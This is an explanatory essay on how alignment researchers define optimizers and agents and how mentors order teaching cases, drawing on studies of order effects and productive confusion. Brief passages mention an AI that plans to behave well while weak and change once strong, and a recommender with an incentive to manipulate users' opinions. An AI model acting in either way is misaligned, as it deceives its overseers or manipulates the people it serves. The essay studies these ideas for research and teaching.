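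A reader answered that one can treat the computer's memory as the configuration, since the output cell ends up containing √2 whatever it contained at first. This is true, but a program that only sets a variable to zero over and over would also qualify. Flint's definition picks out processes that recover, and finding a solution needn't involve recovery, so the definition suits physical steering better than computation.

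The requirement that the target be smaller than the basin is also a problem. Flint suggested in a comment measuring the degree of optimization by comparing their sizes. If the heated room starts anywhere between −10 and 40 °C and ends in a band 2.5 °C wide, the ratio is 20 to 1, or about 4.3 bits. Suppose we add eight lamps and a timer that switches them all off at every step. The lamps have 2⁸, or 256, possible starting arrangements and one final one, so the ratio rises to 5,120 to 1, or about 12.3 bits, even though the thermostat works no better. The commenter who raised this problem of dummy dimensions thought that one might require the simplest description of the system, but recognized that observers with different ideas of simplicity would still disagree.

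For continuous quantities, it may be unclear which set is smaller. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of a square-root algorithm that starts from any positive number and ends near the root. One can pair off the real numbers between 1.414 and 1.415 with all the positive real numbers, so in that sense the two sets are the same size. Comparing lengths avoids this problem, but length depends on how one represents the numbers. On the ordinary number line, the target takes up a vanishing share of the basin. If the program stored x/(1 + x) instead of x, all the positive numbers would fit between 0 and 1, and the target would take up about 0.017 percent of the basin.

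Another objection is that Flint's definition counts a metal bar with one hot end as an optimizing system. Heat spreads through the bar until its temperature is uniform, and this happens again if someone heats another spot. There are many more uneven temperature patterns than uniform ones, so the bar meets the definition. A commenter noted that the bar is in one respect more robust than an AI, because removing a tiny piece of the bar doesn't stop it from conducting heat, while removing a tiny piece of a computer may stop the AI. The same commenter pointed out that a bottle cap springs back when someone squeezes it. The cap therefore fails Flint's definition for the location of the water but meets it for its own shape.

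Flint excludes the universe as a whole because, although it tends toward disorder, nearly all its possible configurations are disordered, so the target is almost as large as the basin. Counting arrangements of atoms would exclude the bar for the same reason, since nearly all its arrangements are evenly warm. But it would also exclude the ball in the valley, which comes to rest only because friction turns its motion into heat, which can spread among the atoms in a vast number of ways. Another commenter made this point about a mushroom growing in a sealed container. The laws of physics do not allow a closed system to squeeze many microscopic configurations into a few. Flint's targets therefore have to consist of broad features, such as position or temperature, that an observer chooses.

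Closed systems also run down eventually, and even a sealed tree ends as a mixture of gases. Flint proposes either assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit. *Defining optimization* similarly suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of the path a system takes.

Flint agreed that a galaxy with a large black hole added in the middle would be an optimizing system whose target is a really big black hole, and that it would be much like a ball rolling downhill. Flint also conceded that the definition was not yet a good account of agency.

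Flint's definition can also exclude a capable agent, which is a worse result. A commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible, and which drops that goal once anything disturbs the pieces. Its target is the same as its basin, so the definition excludes it for the same reason as the bottle cap, even if it can outwit anyone who tries to steal the set. Flint could reply that the thief is part of the configuration. The basin would then include states with a thief in the room, and the target only those in which the thief has gone. With this change, the AI meets the definition, but only for an observer who already knows what it is guarding against.

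### Adapting to changed effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents rather than optimizers. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is one, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

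Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way with a probability of 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips three times in four. Choosing left now gives it a chance of 0.7. A mouse that has had time to learn about the ice will switch to left, which is evidence that it was choosing for the sake of the result.

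Further experiments can separate a goal from a means to it. The mouse responds to changes in the ice because the ice affects where it ends up. If the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop responding to the ice. It would still respond to changes in what gets it the cheese, so the cheese is the goal. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that labels the decisions and goals in a causal diagram, given enough experimental results.

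They consider a thermostat whose heater has been replaced with a device that cools the room whenever the thermostat switches it on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. In the simulated room, it would sense the cold and leave the cooler running until the room reached −20 °C. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same reasoning applies to the bottle cap. The cap would not grow to fit a wider bottle, but its designers would have made a bigger one.

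A population adapts without a designer. If the climate became wetter and plants with shallow roots left more offspring, shallow roots would spread. Evolution meets the definition if we treat the mix of variants as the policy, but many of its products do not. A warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick, for example, is like the thermostat because its response stays the same when the effects of feeding change.

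Kenton and colleagues say that most agents trained by reinforcement learning resemble the thermostat, since their policy can't change once training has ended. This claim needs some care with newer systems, because a fixed policy can include instructions for using new information. A language model, for example, can act differently when someone tells it that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, even though nobody has retrained it.

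The answer therefore depends heavily on what the system has had a chance to learn. The woman who unknowingly destroys paintings with her button doesn't change what she does, but she still has a goal. Someone applying the definition has to give the system time to learn about the change, and with enough time even the thermostat will change, because people who know about the cooler will design a new model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that someone must also choose which variables to include. If the diagram contains the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will label the position as the goal.

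### Predicting behavior from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea of the intentional stance into a number. A system is goal-directed toward something to the extent that the hypothesis that it is pursuing that thing predicts its behavior well. For a single decision, the measure is

score = average of log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/n)

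where n is the number of available actions. The second part is what a random guess would achieve, so the score is the improvement over guessing.

A mouse can pursue cheese clumsily, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of skill. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behavior that would achieve it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. They use whichever level predicts the mouse best. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the prediction's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess averages log 0.5, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

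Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the measure, and it is always zero for a goal that the system can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative but leave them positive for simplicity.

Suppose the room is equally likely to be at 15 or 25 °C, and the goal is to bring it closer to 20. The thermostat turns the heater on in the first case and off in the second, so it scores 0.69, as high as the perfect mouse. *Discovering Agents* gives the opposite result for the thermostat, although Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both that paper and this measure. The measure depends on how the device behaves with the heater it has, whereas the earlier definition depends on how it would behave with a different one.

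The bottle cap's score depends on the actions it is counted as having. If it can only stay where it is, n is 1 and the score is zero. If popping off counts as a second action, the cap always takes the action that keeps the water in, and it also scores 0.69. The formula doesn't determine which count is right.

For evolution, suppose we treat the root depth of a randomly chosen plant in the meadow as the decision, and leaving more offspring as the goal. The score is about 0.69 when 99.9 percent of the plants have deep roots, and zero when half do. At the start, when only 0.1 percent do, it is also about 0.69, because the mix is what we would expect if the goal were to leave fewer offspring. Yet deep roots have the same advantage throughout. The score measures the current mix of plants, which reflects how long selection has been acting, and is a poor measure of selection itself. A modeler could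 treat something else as the decision, such as the change from one generation to the next, and get a different answer.

### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They begin with variants of the mouse example. In one, a stone that craves cheese replaces the mouse. Since the stone can't move, its best behavior is indistinguishable from random behavior. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

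Neither example is a strong objection to the measure. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the rule about goals a system can't affect may already deal with the stone. In the black-hole case, both directions lead to the same result, so the goal doesn't help predict behavior and every behavior scores zero. They object that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviors equally goal-directed. But a score of zero means that the behavior is no evidence of a goal, which is correct because watching a mouse fall into a black hole can't show whether it wanted to.

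They make a better point about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals would lead to the same run. Swapping the cheese can sometimes distinguish them, but a goal can always be described in more detail. The thermostat presents the same difficulty, since its goal may be a warm room or a particular thermometer reading.

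Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that networks don't store their goals in a recognizable form, since there are many ways to achieve the same goal. If they are right, the objective that Hubinger's definition requires would be hard to find. But their networks only sorted points into two groups and ran no search, so they had no objective of that kind. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that their classifier may have been unsuited to the job.

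Someone has to choose the variables and the candidate goals before measuring anything, but that doesn't make the result a matter of opinion. Anyone who accepts the description of the mouse and its options will calculate 0.19. In the same way, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and anyone can measure either. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions. To assess safety, they would rather watch how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, which doesn't require deciding what the systems' goals are.

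### Four ways to respond to an awkward case

Mathematicians have also had to decide what to do with examples that don't fit. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagines a class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil then presents a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some pupils say the hollow cube isn't a proper solid and change the definition to exclude it. Others limit the formula to solids without hollows. The most productive response is to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and make that step a condition of the theorem.

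Yudkowsky's rule that there must be no better description without optimization resembles the pupils' first move, because it mainly excludes cases like the coin that always lands heads. Flint's requirement of recovery is more like a condition taken from a proof, because it excludes the bottle cap for a reason that also explains why the ball and the tree are included.

Others accept the odd result. Dovetail says that simple attractors, such as the ball in its valley, are optimizers, and that the interesting ones are agents. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with its designers is an agent, which they consider an insight about where simple systems get their goals. Accepting the ball as an optimizer means giving up only an intuition, whereas a pupil in Lakatos's classroom who accepts the hollow cube as a polyhedron has to give up Euler's formula as it stands.

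Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer, and instead describes a person trying to earn money, together with the economy, as an optimizing system that needs the liver to work. For Flint, asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether the planet or the star is the part that orbits. *Optimizer* supports this up to a point by noting that a part which optimizes in one place may stop doing so in another; a thermostat lying on a desk, for example, doesn't steer anything.

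Filan replied that the liver clearly is an optimizer, since it reliably performs tasks for the body. The question was whether it optimizes for income, and the answer was no. Flint's response doesn't address that, because one can ask what a part contributes without supposing that it does all the optimizing. Flint's own notion of duality also implies that some systems, such as the robot and the ball, have a part that optimizes. Changing the question is justified for the tree, but for the liver it sets aside a question that has a reasonable answer.

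In Lakatos's classroom, the proof shows which conditions matter. No theorem about optimization can do this, but a practical purpose can. In the essay *Disguised Queries* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a factory whose workers sort blue, egg-shaped objects from red cubes. The factory sorts them because most of the blue ones contain vanadium and most of the red ones contain palladium. When a worker finds an object that is neither, he should find out which metal it contains instead of arguing about which kind it really is.

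Filan's engineer wants to know whether a controller might pursue its own objective in a new setting, so it matters whether the controller runs a search. Flint's definition is enough for someone who wants to know whether a room will warm up again after a draft. Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a content recommender that learns from a model of its users' clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded that the recommender had no incentive to manipulate users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that if the model comes from past data on users, the recommender's policy may depend on how its recommendations change those opinions, which is useful to know whether or not we call it an optimizer.

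### The verdicts side by side

Under the baseline definition, the natural comparison for evolution is a population in which chance alone decides who reproduces. In the meadow, deep roots would probably have stayed rare by chance alone, so selection counts as optimizing for them. Among the cooperators, average fitness would have stayed near 7 instead of falling to 5, so selection does not count as optimizing for fitness there.

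The definitions differ most on the thermostat. In the table, "stated" marks verdicts given by whoever proposed the definition or, for the baseline definition, by its critic Filan. The other verdicts follow from applying the definitions.

| Definition | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results far above a baseline | Yes (stated) | Usually, but the amount depends on the baseline | Yes for deep roots in the meadow; no for average fitness among cooperators |
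| Internal search for a high score on a represented objective | No (stated) | No | Yes (stated), though it represents no objective |
| Return to a small target set after disturbance | No for the water (stated); yes for the cap's own shape | Yes, for the heated room as a whole | Yes for many populations, even where fitness falls; yes for life on Earth (stated), with no clear target |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects | No alone; yes with its designers | No alone; yes with its designers (both stated) | Yes, if the mix of variants is the policy |
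| Behavior that a goal predicts well | Zero or the maximum, depending on its options | Yes, with a high score | Depends on what counts as the decision |

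## How mentors choose and order the cases

The proposed definitions disagree most about the thermostat, so a newcomer's verdict on it helps a mentor guess which definition the newcomer is leaning toward. But the verdict may also depend on which case came just before the thermostat. A thermostat seems more like an optimizer after a bottle cap than after evolution, so mentors have to think about the order of the cases as well as which ones to use.

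Mentors have written about how they choose and order the cases mostly in forum posts, lists of exercises and program reports. They describe what they assigned or recommended, and sometimes why. They did not observe lessons or test what learners understood afterwards, so their accounts are evidence of what experienced people consider sensible, which may differ from what works.

### Demski's list and Flint's pairs

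Demski's *Selection vs Control* lists bottle caps, thermostats, plants, guided missiles and chess programs, in that order. Each item has something the previous one lacks, which makes the list easy to use as a lesson plan, although Demski intended it for a different purpose, to ask when a powerful control process becomes an agent.

A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors and no actuators (parts that act on the surroundings). It may do its job very well, but always in the same predictable way. A thermostat adds feedback, since it senses an error and corrects it. A plant adds complexity, with many sensors and responses that together achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings. A guided missile adds a simple model of the world, which it uses to track its target. If a cloud briefly hid the target, the missile could keep flying toward where the target ought to be, whereas a thermostat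 that lost its reading would have no information to act on. Demski believed that missiles steer by fixed formulas, but was not sure that real ones do. A chess program adds search, because it considers many moves and evaluates each one.

Of the five cases, only the chess program clearly meets the definition in Hubinger and colleagues. Demski thought that things become "agent-like" earlier in the list, but didn't say where. The middle cases also matter for safety. Demski suggested that an AI system could steer powerfully toward the wrong thing without searching internally, as a plant steers toward light. Such a system might do serious harm, but it would not plan to behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong enough.

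The list is less orderly than it looks. Moving from an ordinary thermostat to a plant adds complexity but removes the explicit set point. Neighboring items also differ in several ways, so a learner who rejects the thermostat and accepts the plant may be impressed by the plant's many responses or may just be reacting to its being alive. Evolution is missing because the list ranks controllers and Demski counts evolution as selection. A mentor who wants to use all three puzzle cases has to decide where to put it.

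Flint's essay instead compares nearly identical scenes, such as a ball rolling into a valley by itself and the same ball pushed there by a robot. Only the robot is new, so a learner who describes the two scenes differently must be responding to it. Both scenes are optimizing systems by Flint's definition, so the pair is better for teaching differences of degree than for testing how a learner distinguishes optimizing systems from other systems.

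A mentor who wants opposite verdicts could compare a thermostat with a timer that runs the same heater for three of every five time steps. In the simulated room, only the thermostat still holds the temperature when the weather turns colder. A learner who calls the thermostat an optimizer but not the timer is almost certainly using feedback as the criterion.

In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail lists four difficult cases for people trying to write a formal definition: trivial targets, systems that settle into an attractor as the ball does, ergodic systems and the capped bottle. An ergodic system eventually passes through all its possible states, so it is hard to say that it tends toward any of them. A beginner can discuss the ball and the bottle immediately, but needs some mathematics to see why an ergodic system is puzzling.

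### Exercises, explainers and a forum reply

Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* contains a few dozen problems for people who have covered the material of an introductory course. They range from standard textbook knowledge to open research questions, and Ngo rated the difficulty of each from one to three stars. Ngo had not tried to solve all of them and warned that the ratings might be badly wrong. Ngo thinks the ideal exercise "can be stated clearly" and seems well defined but turns out to be deep, a description that fits the bottle cap case well.

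Two of the exercises are close to the puzzles about optimization. In one, learners explain why inferring people's values from their behavior ever works, given that one can assign any values to a human being. This is another form of the problem of trivial targets. In the other, learners read about two existing tests of whether a neural network plans ahead, then invent a new one. One existing test is to give the network more time before it has to act and check whether it does better. The other is to compare the Go program AlphaGo with a version of itself that has no search. To invent a third test, learners have to decide how planning would show in a network's behavior.

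In the insect exercise, the learner predicts the result of an old study in which researchers split insects into groups and selected in favor of smaller groups, to find out whether the insects would evolve to restrain their breeding. The learner then follows a link to some answers and considers whether a particular bias influenced the prediction. Ngo rated the exercise one star.

A prediction is useful only if the learner makes it before seeing the answer. In another exercise on the list, the link to a post came before the instruction to think before reading it. A reader suggested swapping them because some people click on every link, and Ngo did so. The insect exercise also needs a careful answer key. If the study is Wade's work on flour beetles, a learner who predicts restraint is partly right, and a mentor who replies only that the beetles turned to cannibalism is giving an incomplete answer.

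*Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes how Dovetail trains people in this subject. The group's founder chose three fellows from 14 applicants and added a fourth from an earlier project. The fellows worked about 1,000 hours in total over the first three months. They wrote four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers.

The founder encourages fellows to write explainers, partly because good explanations of research are scarce and partly because fellows discover where their understanding stops by writing one. But explainers take a long time to write, which leaves less time for research. Participants in the earlier project had spent most of three months getting up to speed, and the new group did the same. The founder concluded that preparing someone for research in the field takes about three months, and extended the fellowship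 by four months.

Three months is an estimate from two small groups under one leader, and the founder thinks their own limitations as a mentor partly explain the lack of papers. The fellows also had four different projects, which gave them less reason to work together. The founder regretted not asking them to present their projects to one another after a few weeks. The report doesn't cover lessons on the bottle cap or the thermostat. But if preparation takes three months, an hour on three puzzles can only be a small part of it, and a mentor might use the puzzles as material for a learner's first explainer.

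Most newcomers don't have a mentor. In 2026 one of them posted *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss such questions. While reading about how to control AI systems, the newcomer had noticed that writers often distinguish a system that carries out a policy from one that pursues an outcome despite obstacles.

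The reply began with the rule of thumb that a thing is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches a target from any starting point and past any obstacle. It then linked to the essays by Filan and Flint, and ended by comparing AlphaGo, which tries to win every game, with a language model that has had only its initial training on text and whose behavior changes radically if someone changes its prompt.

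This answers the question well, but it gives the rule before the puzzles. The rule of thumb is close to Flint's definition and already excludes the bottle cap, which can't bring back water that has escaped. A newcomer who then reads Filan's essay will already know the solution, and may not notice that defining optimization by its results ever seemed attractive.

### A reconstructed session

A mentor could instead ask for the definition first. The session described here and both learners are fictional. The session is based on these lists and the arguments about each case.

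The mentor asks Ines and Tomas to write a one-sentence definition of an optimizer. Before any discussion, they also write down whether a bottle cap, a thermostat and evolution are optimizers, with a reason for each. They keep these notes because people who have just improved a definition can easily forget what they thought ten minutes earlier.

Ines writes that an optimizer makes a desired result much more likely than it would otherwise be. She has already said that the thermostat and evolution are optimizers and the cap isn't. The mentor points out that a capped bottle is much more likely to keep its water than an open one, so her definition includes the cap. The mentor lets her choose whether to accept the cap as an optimizer or change the definition. She adds that an optimizer must sense how things are and respond.

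Her new definition excludes the cap and keeps the thermostat, but it doesn't clearly cover evolution, because a meadow where deep-rooted plants are spreading has no sensor. Ines could say that the plants' deaths "sense" the dry soil, but then a valley would also "sense" the ball rolling through it. A better definition replaces sensing with recovery, so that an optimizer is something that brings about a result and does so again after a disturbance. The meadow meets this condition because deep-rooted plants spread again if someone replants ordinary ones.

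The word "desired" is still a problem, because nobody in the meadow desires deep roots. The mentor can add the case of the population in which selection replaces cooperators with defectors and leaves every animal worse off. Once Ines drops "desired", her definition is close to Flint's.

Tomas writes that an optimizer compares options and picks the best one. He has answered that the bottle cap and the thermostat aren't optimizers and that evolution is. His answer about the cap is consistent with his definition. The mentor can still ask why popping off isn't one of the cap's options, but Tomas probably won't change his mind.

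The thermostat is harder for Tomas because it seems to choose between "on" and "off". He replies that it only compares a reading with a number and never considers what either setting would lead to. This is a good reply, and he adds to his definition that an optimizer must evaluate what its options would lead to. But evolution doesn't meet the new definition, because no part of a meadow evaluates anything. Tomas has to either withdraw his verdict that evolution is an optimizer or relax the definition so that trying out variants and keeping the more successful ones counts as evaluating them.

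If Tomas relaxes his definition, the mentor can ask about a sieve, which keeps large stones and lets small ones through. Demski calls a filter like this the most basic example of selection, but says its ability to optimize is limited because it works in a single pass. Tomas might then require that the survivors produce new variants for another round of sorting. His definition would now be close to what Demski means by natural selection, and it would exclude the thermostat, which Ines's definition includes.

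Both learners should test their final definitions on a case they haven't discussed, such as the timer. They can easily repair a definition by adding an exception for the case that broke it, and a new case quickly shows whether the repair helps with any other case.

The session goes differently for the two learners because the cases challenge different definitions. The bottle cap is a problem for definitions based on results, and evolution is a problem for definitions that require some part of the system to do the evaluating. A mentor who has read what the learners wrote can start with the case most likely to challenge their definitions, which seems better than using the same order for everyone.

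### Starting with evolution

If Ines began with evolution, she would have to drop "desired" from her definition immediately. The revised definition would work for the thermostat but fail on the bottle cap. She would then be less likely to add a sensor requirement, because she would already have accepted an optimizer without one. She might reach the idea of recovery after one revision instead of two. Tomas would have to abandon his definition within minutes, before he had worked out what he meant by comparing options.

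Evolution also makes it harder to rely on the usual signs of an optimizer, such as a designer or a written goal, because it has neither. It may be the best first case for someone who knows biology well or has written programs that imitate selection.

For most other learners, the bottle cap is probably a better first case. Everyone understands how a cap works, so a disagreement about it is likely to be about the word "optimizer". Few of the students in Shtulman's study reasoned about evolution as Darwin did, so a mentor who opens with evolution may spend the hour correcting the biology.

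### Whether order changes verdicts

These guesses about Ines and Tomas assume that earlier cases influence how people judge later ones. The best evidence for this comes from moral philosophy, which also relies on awkward cases. In the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In a version called Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, someone can stop it only by pushing a person in front of it.

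Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Among the philosophers, 73 percent judged Push and Switch equally good or bad when they saw Push first, compared with 54 percent when they saw Switch first. The order affected the other groups about as much. After condemning pushing, people tended to condemn flipping the switch too, but most of those who first approved of flipping the switch still condemned pushing.

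The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of bringing it about, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel reported in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62 percent of the philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases worked in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. Schwitzgebel interpreted this to mean that some philosophers had let the order influence their verdicts and then chosen a principle to fit. A learner who repairs a definition after each case could easily do the same.

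Three years later, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to make the effect go away. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

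| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as everyone else. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others but showed order effects of the same size. Philosophers who said they already knew the cases, had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue did no better.

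However, the effect on principles did not reappear in the new study, where 59 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second. The evidence that order changes verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes the general principles people accept afterwards, and a mentor should worry more about the effect on verdicts.

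In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini objected to the 2012 study on the grounds that philosophers know these cases well and should have repeated their usual answers. Those who didn't may never have had settled opinions, which would not count against philosophers who rely only on settled ones. Rini also pointed out that only a minority shifted, and estimated it at 42 percent by subtracting 28 percent from 70. That figure is a minimum, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The objection doesn't reassure mentors, because newcomers to optimization have no settled opinions about bottle caps and so are the people Rini would expect to be swayed.

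The philosopher Mike Otsuka reported some classroom evidence in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. He had taught undergraduates some trolley cases in an unusual order, starting with one like Push, and most of those who voted then condemned killing one person to save five in a later case where the track forms a loop. Philosophers mostly approve of diverting the trolley in loop cases, but Otsuka suggested that they might not if they had first met such cases alongside Push. His evidence is only suggestive, because the students voted by a show of hands and he had no comparison class. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong connection between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they reached.

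Nobody in these studies judged whether anything was an optimizer, and it is hard to predict which way the order of cases would shift such judgments. People judged Switch more like Push when it followed Push, but a thermostat might seem less like an optimizer after evolution, because it is so simple by comparison. Order would probably affect judgments of the thermostat most, since competent people disagree about it most.

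### What a mentor can do about order

The easiest precaution is to vary the order between learners. If Ines starts with the cap and Tomas with evolution, and they disagree about the thermostat, they can ask whether starting with different cases caused the disagreement. A mentor who always starts with the cap would never notice the problem, because the cap would sway everyone in the same direction.

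A program would need about 40 learners in each order to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an order effect as large as the one on Switch. Dovetail, which takes four fellows at a time, would need about 20 cohorts.

A learner who changes their verdict on the thermostat after seeing the bottle cap may have learned something from the cap, as the mentor intended, rather than been biased by the order of the cases. To distinguish learning from bias, the mentor can ask for all three verdicts again at the end, when everyone has seen the same cases. If learners who saw them in different orders now agree, their earlier differences were probably stages in learning. If their verdicts still depend on which case they saw first, the order is probably still affecting them.

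The mentor should also describe the cases to everyone in the same words. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios with favorable or unfavorable wording. In one, making a loud noise would draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Some participants read that the swimmers would be saved, and others that the fisherman would be killed. Across the five scenarios, wording influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. A mentor who says that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 °C similarly hints that it is an optimizer.

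Advice to think harder probably won't be enough, since the enforced delay helped so little. Schwitzgebel was unsure whether telling people about order effects would help either, because it might make them try harder to be consistent with their first answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback is more promising, but feedback requires correct answers, which these puzzles don't have. A mentor can give feedback on a prediction, such as whether a room will warm up again after a draft, but not on whether the thermostat is really an optimizer.

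Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, concludes that philosophers' supposed expertise in judging cases by intuition is "largely a myth", and recommends that they always argue for their verdicts, even when the intuition is strong. Learners can also give reasons for their verdicts. "It never considers what would happen if the heater stayed off" is more useful to a mentor than "the thermostat just seems too simple", because it is a claim about how the device works that another learner can check, regardless of the order in which they saw the cases.

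## When confusion helps a learner

In the session with Ines, the mentor could have begun by explaining why a bottle cap is a problem for definitions based on results. It takes longer to let her write such a definition and then show her that it includes the cap, and doing so leaves her confused for a while. Mentors who prefer this method assume the confusion is worth it. Education researchers have tested similar assumptions, mostly in mathematics and science, by comparing students who attempt a problem before hearing an explanation with students who hear the explanation first.

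### What a failed attempt can show

The education researcher Manu Kapur developed a teaching method he calls "productive failure". Students work on a problem before they have the concepts to solve it, and the teacher then explains the standard solution by comparing it with their attempts. In one of his best-known tasks, students who have not yet learned about standard deviation try to invent a measure of how consistently soccer players score.

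Suppose one player scores 10, 14, 14, 14 and 18 goals in five seasons, and another scores 10, 10, 14, 18 and 18. A student might subtract each player's lowest total from the highest. The answer is 8 for both, even though the first player had three identical seasons and the second swung between good years and bad ones. This shows the student that the measure depends only on the best and worst seasons. The standard deviation takes account of how far each season is from the average, and comes to about 2.5 goals for the first player and 3.6 for the second. A student who learned that formula first could calculate both figures correctly without wondering why it includes every season, but someone who has just seen the simpler measure fail knows the reason.

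*Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?* (He, Fiorella and Lemons, 2025) summarizes how attempting a problem before instruction is thought to help. The attempt brings to mind what students already know, shows them the limits of that knowledge, and directs their attention to the problem's important features. It may also make them want to hear the solution. Ines's first definition was based only on results, so once she sees that it includes the bottle cap, she has a reason to care about what happens after a disturbance.

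### Confusion that ends and confusion that doesn't

*Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) says that people become confused when new information conflicts with what they know or when they can't connect it to what they know. In one of the paper's experiments, people studied how devices such as doorbells work and then tried to diagnose a fault. They reported more confusion than when they had only studied a working device. D'Mello and Graesser also describe an experiment in which unfamiliar poems interested readers who had enough background to understand them and confused readers who didn't.

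In *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, Lehman (2014) distinguishes productive confusion, which the learner resolves, from hopeless confusion, which the learner can't resolve because they lack the knowledge or motivation. Researchers had seen both in students working with a computer tutor. Some engaged students became confused, worked out the difficulty and became engaged again. Others went from confusion to frustration, then alternated between frustration and boredom.

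In the experiments for *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), Sidney D'Mello, Lehman and two co-authors set out to confuse students. The students discussed the flaws in research studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. Sometimes the characters contradicted each other, and sometimes both were wrong. The students had to decide whose opinion was better. The website Mempowered reports that 64 students took part in the first of the two experiments. The contradictions had no effect on learning unless they confused the students, who then did substantially better on later tests, including tests with new material.

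The experimenters chose which discussions contained contradictions, but they could not control which students became confused. A student who noticed a contradiction may simply have been paying more attention, which would also have improved the test score. The experiments are therefore better evidence that contradictions can help students learn than that the feeling of confusion caused the learning.

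Lehman later ran two more experiments with contradictory characters, this time adding help for confused students. The effort students put into using the help affected whether they resolved their confusion, and they learned when the help gave them a chance to stop and think. In recordings of expert human tutors that Lehman examined, however, the tutors most often responded to a confused student by explaining the material directly. Other researchers, after studying more than 100 hours of tutoring, recommended asking the student to reason toward a solution and then to explain it, and supplying the answer only if the student can't find one. A mentor can follow the same order, as long as the mentor explains before the learner gives up.

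### Analyzing cases before a lecture

An older set of experiments is closer to what mentors do with bottle caps and thermostats, because the students compared cases. Schwartz and Bransford (1998), in *A Time for Telling*, gave psychology students simplified results from experiments on memory. One set of results listed what six people had written about a typical visit to the doctor. Five mentioned reading a magazine, for example, but only one mentioned following the nurse. The students looked for patterns and graphed them without being told what the experiments were meant to show.

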